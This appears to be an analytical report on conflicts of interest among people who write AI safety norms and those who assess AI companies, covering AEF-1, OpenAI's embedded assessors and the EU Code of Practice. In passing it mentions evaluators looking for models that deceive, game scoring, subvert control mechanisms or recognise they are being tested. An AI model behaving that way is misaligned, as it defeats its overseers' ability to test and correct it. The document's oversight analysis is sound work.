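The shortage of experts is not a good reason to leave these questions out. It may justify letting a former OpenAI employee evaluate OpenAI, since few other people know the systems as well, but readers should still know about the connection. A question about the past four years would take evaluators a few minutes to answer and would exclude nobody.

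He is also right that AEF-1 does not expressly bar control by a competitor. Its condition on control names only the system provider, so OpenAI could control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic without breaching that condition. The gap is odd because the questions on employment and ownership do cover competitors. An evaluator controlled by a rival would probably judge too harshly, a risk that most discussions of independence ignore.

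He cites the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write treatment guidelines for doctors. Their rules count a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one in the guideline. A member with such a tie may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. This would be a useful model for AI. A specialist who used to work for a developer, or who has ties to its rival, could explain the evidence to the assessment team and leave the conclusions to others, so the team would keep most of the specialist's expertise.

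Bak-Coleman's example of a competitor's stake is Anthropic's April 2025 investment in Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI appointed Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and an early investor often has little.

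The Forum's open letter is stricter on this point than its standard. It says embedded evaluators "should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies", which covers competitors as well as the company under evaluation. This partly closes the gap, but a letter is easier to ignore than a standard, and "owned" may not include a minority stake.

His third criticism is that AEF-1 is too soft on ties to family, friends and colleagues. In the invented case, the shares belong to a sister. A rule about a spouse's shares would not cover hers, nor would it cover a spouse's board seat, which was the issue in the dispute over METR's investigation of OpenAI. The general condition therefore has to cover most such ties. Listing every friendship would be impractical in a field where many people know one another, but evaluators could reasonably report close relationships with the people whose work or decisions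 they are assessing.

The fourth concerns future access. An evaluator that wants to return has a reason to avoid offending the company, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this. That seems correct, but the same limit applies to disclosure in general, including the journal rules and the cardiology rule. An evaluator that discloses its hope for another invitation still has a reason to avoid giving offense. Only a right of access that the company cannot withdraw would remove that incentive.

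The last criticism is that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his first essay, Bak-Coleman traces money from billionaires who invest in AI companies, through charities they fund, to evaluators. Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. He says his map of the connections is not exhaustive. METR's ban on donations from employees of frontier AI companies would not cover an investor who has never worked for one.

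He expects people to reply that some of these donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, which would remove their personal gain. But if the charity keeps the shares, the amount it can give away still depends on the company's value. His comparisons with other industries are less convincing. In one of them, the tobacco company Philip Morris itself funded a foundation, whereas most of the money he traces in AI comes from investors and passes through charities. Influence by that route is possible but less direct, and he offers no case in which a donor's holdings changed a finding. He would answer that public trust also matters, and that people cannot judge a connection they don't know about.

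Bak-Coleman reports only one response from the Forum's side. After his first essay, people involved in the project contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1, which became the subject of his second essay, published on 3 December 2026. A defender could add that AEF-1, by its title, sets only minimum conditions. In its letter, the Forum calls AEF-1 one example of what is needed and concedes that "far more work will be necessary".

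Even so, a look-back period would be a modest addition. Bak-Coleman notes that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are specific to AI, that about a third are self-citations, and that the standard does not engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest. He also describes a field in which people move freely between companies, charities and evaluators. People who regard such moves as normal may not think to ask about them, which would be the kind of blind spot that critics of overlap predict. The drafters may also have kept the list of questions short to encourage adoption. The published text is consistent with both explanations, and only the drafting history could distinguish between them.

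His criticism depended on public information. METR disclosed the job talks, the Transluce co-author lists the consulting on their own website, and a company announcement reported Anthropic's investment in Goodfire. He would have found much less to write about a secretive evaluator, so the number of conflicts critics find is a poor guide to which evaluators have the most. But he had to gather these facts from several places, whereas a good checklist would have listed them together.

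### Embedded assessors

Independence became a more pressing issue in September 2026 because companies began offering outside evaluators insider access. Anthropic pledged to host embedded assessors, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems.

Evaluators and companies both moved quickly to set the terms for outside assessment. The Forum published its letter six days after Altman's promise. The signatories, who all signed in a personal capacity, include Transluce's chief executive and two of his colleagues, a member of METR's policy staff, and academics such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors to work to, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should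 test*). A company that sets the agenda for its own assessors also creates a risk of blind spots, which would exist even if no assessor had ever written a rule.

A week later Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, made its own case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The paper argues that outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release, which is too late. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo says that testing the final version could not have caught problems such as the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It concludes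 that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's.

Apollo also wrote that it had been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in companies accepting the argument, much as ARC Evals had when it recommended third-party critique in 2023. The argument about timing is strong regardless, because an outsider who sees only the finished model can't know what happened during training.

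On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors, which are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce and METR had documented roles in AEF-1, Transluce as founder and chair of the Forum and METR through its staff. Apollo had published its own expectations for embedded evaluators. Goodfire has no known role in writing AEF-1 or Apollo's expectations.

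The four have different jobs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to keep them aligned or under control. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for the others. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

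Transluce will spend six weeks examining the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model games its scoring instead of doing the task). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in enough detail to compare them with the Forum's letter.

| What the Forum's letter calls for | Terms of Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|
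| No payment that depends on the findings, and full editorial control for the evaluator | OpenAI pays Transluce nothing but covers computing and workspace. Transluce controls its report, subject to two restrictions on publication. |
| Public release of findings and evidence, with time-limited redactions for a few listed reasons | OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models. |
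| Direct communication with the company's board | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the unredacted findings, and Transluce can take concerns to it. |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | The announcement mentions no such protection. |
| Access like that of highly privileged employees | Transluce gets a handful of models, selected tests and a large number of past transcripts. OpenAI decides on requests for more. |

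The letter also asks companies to use several evaluators with different expertise, and OpenAI did so. The pilot falls furthest short on access and publication. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and it will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce helped write an expectation for developers and has stated that OpenAI's terms do not meet it, which counts against the idea that authors will always be lenient.

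But Transluce accepted the terms. The letter presents its conditions as the minimum for credible embedded evaluation, and the chair of the Forum agreed to less within two months. Companies may conclude that the minimum is negotiable. Transluce calls the pilot a first step, and without it the public would learn nothing about these tests from an outsider. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but he says that it does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord.

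Other researchers were more critical. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said that employees "help you find your blind spots". If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. The last point is true if a standard has to be something companies have agreed to follow, but the Forum's conditions had already been public for two months.

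OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period could fill the gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1, but only if it covers both people who recently left OpenAI and want to assess it, and assessors who want to join OpenAI afterwards. Restricting later employment matters more for job discussions, because an evaluator who can't take a job at the company for a year or two has less reason to seek one during the assessment.

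OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who will work on its premises, and it may screen them for conflicts of interest. A company has good reasons to check who gets access to its secrets. But it will probably notice an assessor's ties to a rival sooner than friendly ties to itself, so its screening does not replace public disclosure.

Apollo's publication terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, do not allow OpenAI to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo calls this right to describe its own constraints "meta-transparency". As with METR's table of redactions, readers learn that something is missing and roughly how much it matters.

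The restriction on internal-only models is harder to make up for in this way. Apollo argued for embedding largely on the grounds that dangers can appear inside a company long before release. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but will publish only about released ones. The board committee will see the rest, so the pilot may improve OpenAI's oversight more than it informs the public.

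Two of the assessors, Apollo and METR, face a self-review threat from past work with OpenAI, separate from any role in writing norms. Apollo worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to stop models from scheming, and it will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages subversion. METR has tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and has provisionally agreed to test it again. If OpenAI made changes on METR's advice after the first test, METR would be judging its own recommendations in the second. None of the four AEF-1 provisions that Bak-Coleman discusses mentions earlier joint work, though the general condition on disclosure would cover it. Apollo described its earlier work in its announcement anyway.

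Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document its conditions in its final report on the pilot. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to do a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write up its findings about OpenAI while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the next stage.

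## Network studies: co-authorship, shared staff and shared funders

A network study could show whether the same small community produces both AI norms and AI assessments, because it covers many people and organisations at once, while a disclosure checklist covers one evaluator at a time. No published study seems to have counted the people who produce both. The closest studies map who co-authors research papers and who funds evaluations.

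In a co-authorship network, each researcher is a point, and a link joins any two who have written a paper together. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, then Ana is one step from Ben and two from Chloe. Analysts can weight the links so that two people with ten joint papers count as closer than two with one. Homophily is people's tendency to work with others like themselves, and analysts usually measure it by the share of links that stay within a group. A bridging author is someone whose collaborations connect two groups that otherwise have little contact.

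### How separate AI safety and AI ethics are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used this method to compare two research communities. AI safety researchers mostly study how to keep advanced systems under control and prevent catastrophes. AI ethics researchers mostly study harms such as bias, discrimination and loss of privacy. The study began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and narrowed them down in three steps:

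1. A keyword search kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. This left 11,831.
2. A language model read each title and abstract and judged whether the main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.
3. Roytburg and Miller dropped everyone with only one of these papers, which left 4,564 authors.

The second step was necessary because the keyword search let in a lot of irrelevant work. On papers Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the search had false positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model agreed closely with two human annotators, so the final set of papers is probably sound.

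They sorted papers into the two fields more crudely. They labeled a paper "safety" or "ethics" if it matched only that field's terms, and "mixed" otherwise. They classified each author the same way, using all of that author's papers. "Testing" and "validation" were on the safety list, so a paper about testing a hiring algorithm for bias could easily be labeled "mixed".

The main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics (the study's measure of homophily). A rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that about half would have done so if authors had chosen partners regardless of field. By that estimate, collaboration between the two fields was about a third as common as expected by chance.

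Of the 4,564 authors, 51% were mixed, meaning their papers used terms from both fields. Among collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and among those involving an ethics researcher, 68.2% were with another ethics researcher. These percentages combine to give the headline figure of 83.1% if there are only two groups, so the calculation seems either to exclude mixed authors or to assign each of them to one field. Either way, the headline figure hides how many authors were mixed.

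The study's claims about bridging authors need more caution. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and the best-connected 5% lay on 88.1%. (The abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are about authors.) When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the paths. The difference is statistically significant but small, so a few prolific people connect most of this network whichever groups one compares.

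Roytburg and Miller call these connections extremely fragile, because the top 5%'s share fell to 50.8% when they removed the 200 best-connected authors. With shuffled labels, it fell to 47.5%. Some of the drop probably results from the method, since the people removed were largely the same people whose share the study was measuring. The rise in homophily to 90.7% after the removal of 400 authors is better evidence that the two fields depend on a small group.

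Safety and ethics researchers are modestly less connected to each other than expected by chance. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when field labels were assigned at random. At seven steps, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The five-step figure was 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15% for pairs of ethics researchers, lower than the rate between the two fields. Safety researchers therefore seem to form a fairly cohesive community, while ethics researchers seem to be split among several.

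### What a shared community might overlook

If safety researchers write most of the norms for advanced AI and also carry out most of the assessments, both could omit a harm that this community considers secondary. Barring authors from assessing their own norms would not help much, because their replacements would come from the same community.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that landmark international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias and fairness, citing the first *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025. That edition did cover bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The criticism fits the second edition better, because *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out those four subjects.

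They announced the change and pointed readers to a United Nations scientific panel for the broader concerns, so this was a deliberate division of labour. A company or an assessor could still overlook risks by treating the narrower list as complete.

There is some evidence that companies neglect these subjects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 third-party evaluations. The developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse, often superficial, and declining in areas such as environmental impact. One would expect this pattern if safety specialists set the agenda or if companies preferred not to publish unflattering numbers, and the study was not designed to separate the two explanations.

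Some people in the safety community have the opposite complaint. The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* describes Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute as part of one social cluster, and objects that evaluation organisations consistently avoid mentioning the risk of human extinction. The objection seems overstated, because METR's reviews of Anthropic discuss catastrophic risk, though that term covers more than extinction. Both complaints could be partly right. A close-knit group might leave out bias because its members think it less urgent, and play down extinction because the subject puts off the companies and governments they work with.

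Roytburg and Miller mapped conference papers, so their findings do not show who writes norms or assesses companies. METR's reviews, company safety frameworks and clauses in codes of practice do not appear in conference proceedings. The study also left out journals, technical reports and preprints, and Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that people can learn from research without collaborating on it. The findings support one premise of the blind-spot argument, that the two fields are fairly separate. Testing the other premise, that norms and assessments both draw on safety, requires different data.

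### Comparing public lists of names

A direct test would start with the drafters of each norm and the people who carried out each assessment, including which norm they applied and when. It would also need an estimate of how many other people could have done the work. Nobody has assembled such records, but some organisations publish names. Four lists show what can and can't be learned from them:

- Brundage and colleagues list 48 authors of *Frontier AI Auditing*, which recommends how outsiders should audit developers.
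- The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* has a chair and 33 writers. It summarises research and makes no specific policy recommendations, so it is not itself a norm.
- Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting of the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. They signed the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), and the third draft by Oliver and colleagues carries the same names.
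- Seven reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a non-profit organisation.

| Lists compared | Number on both | Names |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing* and the *International AI Safety Report* | 9 | Yoshua Bengio, Rishi Bommasani, Ben Bucknall, Stephen Casper, Vasilios Mavroudis, Malcolm Murray, Patricia Paskov, Girish Sastry, Charlotte Stix |
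| *Frontier AI Auditing* and the European code | 4 | Markus Anderljung, Yoshua Bengio, Rishi Bommasani, Anka Reuel |
| *International AI Safety Report* and the European code | 2 | Yoshua Bengio, Rishi Bommasani |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* and the *AI Safety Index* | 1 | Robert Trager |
| *International AI Safety Report* and the *AI Safety Index* | 0 | |
| European code and the *AI Safety Index* | 0 | |

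The lists contain 88 people, 12 of whom appear more than once. The European code, the clearest norm of the four documents, has nobody in common with the *AI Safety Index*, the clearest assessment. The largest overlap is between two documents that did not assess any company. The choice of lists could therefore produce either a high or a low figure for overlap.

The result also depends on who counts as a contributor. Including the *International AI Safety Report*'s advisers and informal reviewers raises its overlap with *Frontier AI Auditing* from 9 to 14. Including only the advisers raises its overlap with the European code from 2 to 4 and adds one *AI Safety Index* reviewer, Stuart Russell. These counts exclude the report's panel of government nominees, which might add more. The range of possible contributors is wider for the European code. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code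 of Practice now available* (2025) credits 13 independent experts with developing the final text but also mentions input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

Trager comes closest to holding both roles. In January 2026 he co-authored *Frontier AI Auditing*, which calls for rigorous independent audits. In July he served on the panel for the *AI Safety Index*, which criticised company safety frameworks for sometimes lacking "genuinely independent audits". But he was one of seven reviewers, and many other people also want such audits. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether he marked companies down more on this point than the other reviewers did.

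Overlap looks much higher when one counts organisations. *Frontier AI Auditing* has three authors from METR, two from Apollo Research and one from Transluce. Three of OpenAI's four embedded assessors therefore employ, or recently employed, someone who helped write recommendations on auditing. Whether any of those six people will work on the assessments matters more for self-review than who employs them.

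A comparison of names can also miss connections. The European code and the *AI Safety Index* share no names, but Trager, an index reviewer, wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with four of the code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs. He also co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) with a fifth, Marta Ziosi. A co-authorship network would link him directly to all five. Two other index reviewers, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, belong to Mila, the Quebec research institute with which Bengio is affiliated.

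Co-authorship can be very weak evidence of a working relationship. A paper with 48 authors creates 1,128 pairs of co-authors, and many of those pairs may never have discussed it. Joint authorship of a two-person paper is much better evidence. Brundage and colleagues explain that each author contributed writing, research or review to at least one section, and that authorship does not mean agreement with every claim.

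Reuel's career suggests that not everyone who writes norms ignores social harms. She led the study of social impact evaluations, contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing* and was a vice-chair of the European code. She seems to be the kind of bridging author that Roytburg and Miller think the field needs. One such person may be able to get a subject onto a drafting group's agenda, but not necessarily keep it there.

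It is hard to judge whether these overlaps are unusually large. The chance formula gives an expected nine shared names if both lists came from a pool of about 180 qualified people. The public lists also contain too little detail to connect drafters with assessments. They rarely show who wrote each passage, and a scorecard panel may not be judging companies against any of the norms on the other lists.

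### Who pays for evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* comes closer to a direct test, although it examines funding rather than authorship. It traces every evaluation cited in 75 company system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations. The same outside evaluators recur across developers, and developers help fund some of them. A small set of charities, companies and governments provides much of the money, and the concentration is significantly greater than random allocation would produce.

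This approach improves on comparing lists of names because it starts from a defined set of assessments and compares the result with chance. However, it relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss some ties. It also doesn't identify who wrote the norms, but a researcher could add that information and measure overlap at the level of organisations with fairly little work.

### Bak-Coleman's map of staff and donors

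Bak-Coleman's map, published on 28 November 2026, covers a wider range of ties, connecting AI companies, charities associated with effective altruism, and members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He had already been collecting data on similar relationships for a separate project on academic research. The map has a detailed version and a simpler one that shows only billionaires, companies, charities and evaluators.

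He used AI extensively to build the visualisation and asked readers to report mistakes. Readers can trace each connection to its source, so false links are fairly easy to catch. Because missing links are harder to notice, the lack of a line between two organisations is not evidence that they are unconnected.

A link in the map can stand for things as different as a grant, a board seat or a job that ended years ago. Rajiv Dattani is a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, and was previously a founding adviser at Transluce. He also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which lists his affiliation as the AI Underwriting Company. These are strong personal connections between two assessors and a document about how to assess. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, has worked for OpenAI, a Georgetown University research centre and the charity Longview Philanthropy. His job at OpenAI bears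 directly on any assessment of OpenAI, while the others mainly show that he has spent his career in the same circles as many other evaluators.

A shared funder is usually weaker evidence of overlap than a shared author. A shared author has worked on both the rule and the assessment, whereas two organisations with the same donor may never have been in contact, and the donor may have had no say in either. One or two large donors can also make a network map look dense, because a charity that supports 20 organisations connects 190 pairs of them.

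Funding can still matter a lot when it is large and close to the company under assessment. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that unrestricted donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees made up 32% of the organization's 2025 revenue, and those from OpenAI employees made up 6%. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and does not give funders editorial control. Losing 32% of its revenue would still hurt, though, and METR doesn't accept such donations. The effect on Transluce's current assessment of OpenAI is hard to predict, because most of this money came from employees of a competitor, and any bias could be against OpenAI.

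Other relationships are commercial. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* says the research organisation gets most of its money from grants and donations but also has contracts with large AI companies, including Google, and with government agencies. Epoch AI worked with OpenAI to create a mathematics benchmark. Jaime Sevilla, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, lists Epoch AI as his affiliation. A map could show a donation, a research contract and a joint project with similar lines, even though they create different incentives.

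Donors may have their greatest influence on which organisations exist. A foundation that worries mainly about catastrophic risk will tend to fund evaluators who test for it, and those evaluators can be honest while all examining the same dangers. The map is consistent with this but can't show that it happened. Showing that would require comparing what evaluators with different funders decided to test.

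### Whether dense ties are normal

The best defence of these connections is that they are to be expected in a young specialist field. Few people have studied how to test advanced AI, so they tend to share former employers and apply to the same foundations. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the state of the science and evaluators' independence, which fits a field still developing its methods.

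Some ties also help evaluators do their job. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* lists the need for skills and information among the main difficulties of evaluation, and recommends brokering relationships between outside evaluators and AI companies. An evaluator with no former company staff and no contacts inside a developer would look very independent on Bak-Coleman's map, but might be much worse at knowing what to ask for.

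He looked for connections among organisations he already suspected of being close, and his map has no comparison group to show whether their ties are excessive. The same exercise might produce an equally dense network for university laboratories or nuclear safety specialists. Roytburg and Miller's study gives a reason for caution, because most of the concentration among bridging authors remained even when they shuffled the labels to make the groups arbitrary.

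But ties that are normal in a small field can still cause problems. Assessors may be reluctant to criticise people they know, or may fail to notice a harm that none of those people studies. An innocent explanation for the ties may not satisfy the public either. Curi reports that some evaluators have already come under attack for their closeness to effective altruism.

If the overlap exists because the field is young, repeat appearances on lists like these should become less common as more people learn to evaluate AI systems, and evaluators should find a wider range of donors. Anyone could check this by repeating the counts each year with the same lists and definition of a contributor. If the number of qualified people doubled and the same dozen names kept appearing, scarcity would no longer convincingly explain the overlap.

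## Committee membership: the European Code of Practice and AI technical standards

Official appointments are easier to interpret than lists of co-authors, because the appointing body states each member's role. The European Commission appointed 13 experts in September 2024 to lead the drafting of a code for AI developers, and 60 in June 2026 to help enforce the law behind that code.

### Who wrote the Code of Practice

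The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties because the Act treats those models as a "systemic risk". The voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The developer xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

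Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. However, the safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so someone must still judge whether a signatory complies.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on these models, opened the drafting to applicants in July 2024. It set up four working groups, each with chairs and vice-chairs. The Commission described their job as synthesising what participants submitted. Nine of the 13 people in these posts signed the safety and security chapter. The other four led the group on transparency and copyright.

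Many more people could comment, and the European Commission received 354 written submissions on the first draft. But access varied a lot. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group, describes working group meetings in which most participants could not unmute themselves. They submitted questions beforehand, voted on which ones the chairs should answer, and reacted with emojis.

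Developers also met the chairs and vice-chairs in separate workshops, starting in October 2024. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list, and about 350 other organisations had no access. The Commission had promised to share the minutes, but the investigators' sources said it did not. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, when the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible.

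Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence and relied partly on anonymous insiders. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that the Commission denied that technology companies had more access than others. The Commission announced the workshops in advance and justified them on the grounds that developers were the Code's main addressees, so the workshops' existence isn't in dispute. It remains unclear how much the workshops changed the text.

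One change matters for blind spots. Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that large-scale illegal discrimination should move from the mandatory list of risks to an optional one. The third draft moved it. The final chapter names four risks that every signatory covered by it must consider:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
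- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

Signatories must also search for other systemic risks, and the chapter lists discriminatory bias as one possible source. The sequence of events doesn't prove the lobbying caused the change. But if this is a blind spot, the companies under assessment may have helped create it. An assessor who had no part in the drafting would still work from the same list.

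The AI Office also hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to help with the drafting process. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells AI services, and several large technology companies were paying members of CEPS. The campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. Insiders told them that the contractors organised meetings, handled communications and summarised written comments. A slanted summary could affect what the chairs noticed, but summarising gives less influence than writing the clauses. The alleged conflict is also financial, so it would exist even if the contractors never assessed anyone.

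### Who judges whether companies comply

The developer is the first assessor. At least once a year after releasing a model, a signatory must review whether its own safety framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it.

Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test their most advanced models, with two exceptions. A model is exempt if it is no riskier than an existing model that counts as safe. A company is also exempt if it has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any, and the Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The company appoints the evaluators. The qualifications listed in the Code are expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, and arrangements for security and confidentiality.

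Samwald and colleagues give three alternative signs of competence for a company's internal and external testers. One is having designed a published test method that is peer-reviewed or widely used, so authorship counts in an assessor's favour. This is a sensible measure of skill, since the designer of a test probably knows best how a model might appear to pass it. It can also create an intellectual conflict of interest, because the designer may be slow to accept that the test no longer works.

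The AI Office's double role is probably the most consequential overlap in the European system. The European Commission (2024) gave it the job of facilitating the Code "from the launch of the work until its finalisation", and it now uses the Code to make the official judgement on compliance. It also chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to keep the Code's application coherent. This arrangement falls short of Kalkar and colleagues' principle that those who set rules should not apply them, even though outside experts led the drafting. Regulators often write guidance and then enforce it, however, and a company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

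The AI Office buys much of its technical expertise from outside contractors. Its tender, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, has six parts. Four match the Code's four named risks, a fifth covers "sociotechnical" risks, and the last is for testing software. For each risk, contractors hold workshops, describe how harm could occur, and produce thresholds to guide the tests. They also carry out complex evaluations on request and build tests that only the Commission can see.

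FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), it says it will give the AI Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of advanced models. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, which also rates companies' risk management. The subcontractors include GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

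This contract could create overlap even if the contractor has no connection to the Code's authors. A contractor that helps to set a threshold and then measures a model against it has worked on both the rule and the assessment. The degree of overlap depends largely on whether the AI Office adopts the thresholds unchanged. If its own staff revise them and decide how to act on the results, the contractor's role is closer to that of a laboratory.

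Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, is a clearer case. It is developing risk models and evaluations for sociotechnical risks to support enforcement of the Act until the end of 2028. The company says this builds on its earlier work "supporting the AI Office with the preparation of the first Code of Practice". It does not say whether that support included drafting, so it may have played only a small part in writing the Code.

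Sociotechnical risks usually include harms that depend on how people and institutions use AI, such as discrimination. The Commission is therefore paying for work beyond the Code's four named risks, and one of the organisations doing that work helped to prepare the Code. This counts against the idea that people who help write a norm will study only the risks it names. But they may need somebody else to commission the broader work, as the AI Office did here.

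### The scientific panel

The Commission appointed the scientific panel on 1 June 2026 to advise the AI Office and national authorities on how to test models and which models count as a systemic risk. Its 60 members serve renewable two-year terms. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the panel can also formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, which may lead to an investigation, and that individual members may evaluate models.

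Four of the Code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs appear on the panel's roster, which the European Commission publishes. The table also lists organisations with documented roles in both writing and assessing AI norms.

| Person or organisation | Part in the Code | Part in enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, technical measures to reduce risk | Panel member |
| Matthias Samwald | Chair, risk assessment | Panel member |
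| Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair, company governance | Panel member |
| Céline Castets-Renard | Vice-chair, transparency and copyright | Panel member |
| AI Office | Organised the drafting | Assesses compliance |
| Technopolis Group | Supported the preparation | Develops evaluations for the AI Office |
| GovAI | Employed Anderljung during the drafting | Subcontractor to FAR.AI on threat modelling |

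A Michael Chen sits on the panel, and a Michael Chen co-wrote *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compares company practices with the Code's third draft. The name is too common to count as a match without further evidence. The four people in the table have more distinctive names and well-known work in the field, so mistaken identity is unlikely.

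An overlap of four people is not surprising. If the Commission had drawn 13 drafters and 60 panel members at random from 200 qualified people, we would expect about four people to be in both groups (13 × 60 ÷ 200 = 3.9). With a pool of 400, we would expect about two. The real selection was far from random, since people had to apply and at least four-fifths of the panel had to be European. But an overlap of four gives little reason to suspect that the Commission favoured the Code's drafters.

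The roster also weakens the argument that scarcity makes overlap unavoidable. The Commission found 56 experts who had not led the drafting, and its rules provide for a reserve list of qualified applicants who were not selected. The Commission could assign any task of judging compliance with the Code to someone who did not lead the drafting. This would be harder for narrow subjects on which only a few panel members are experts.

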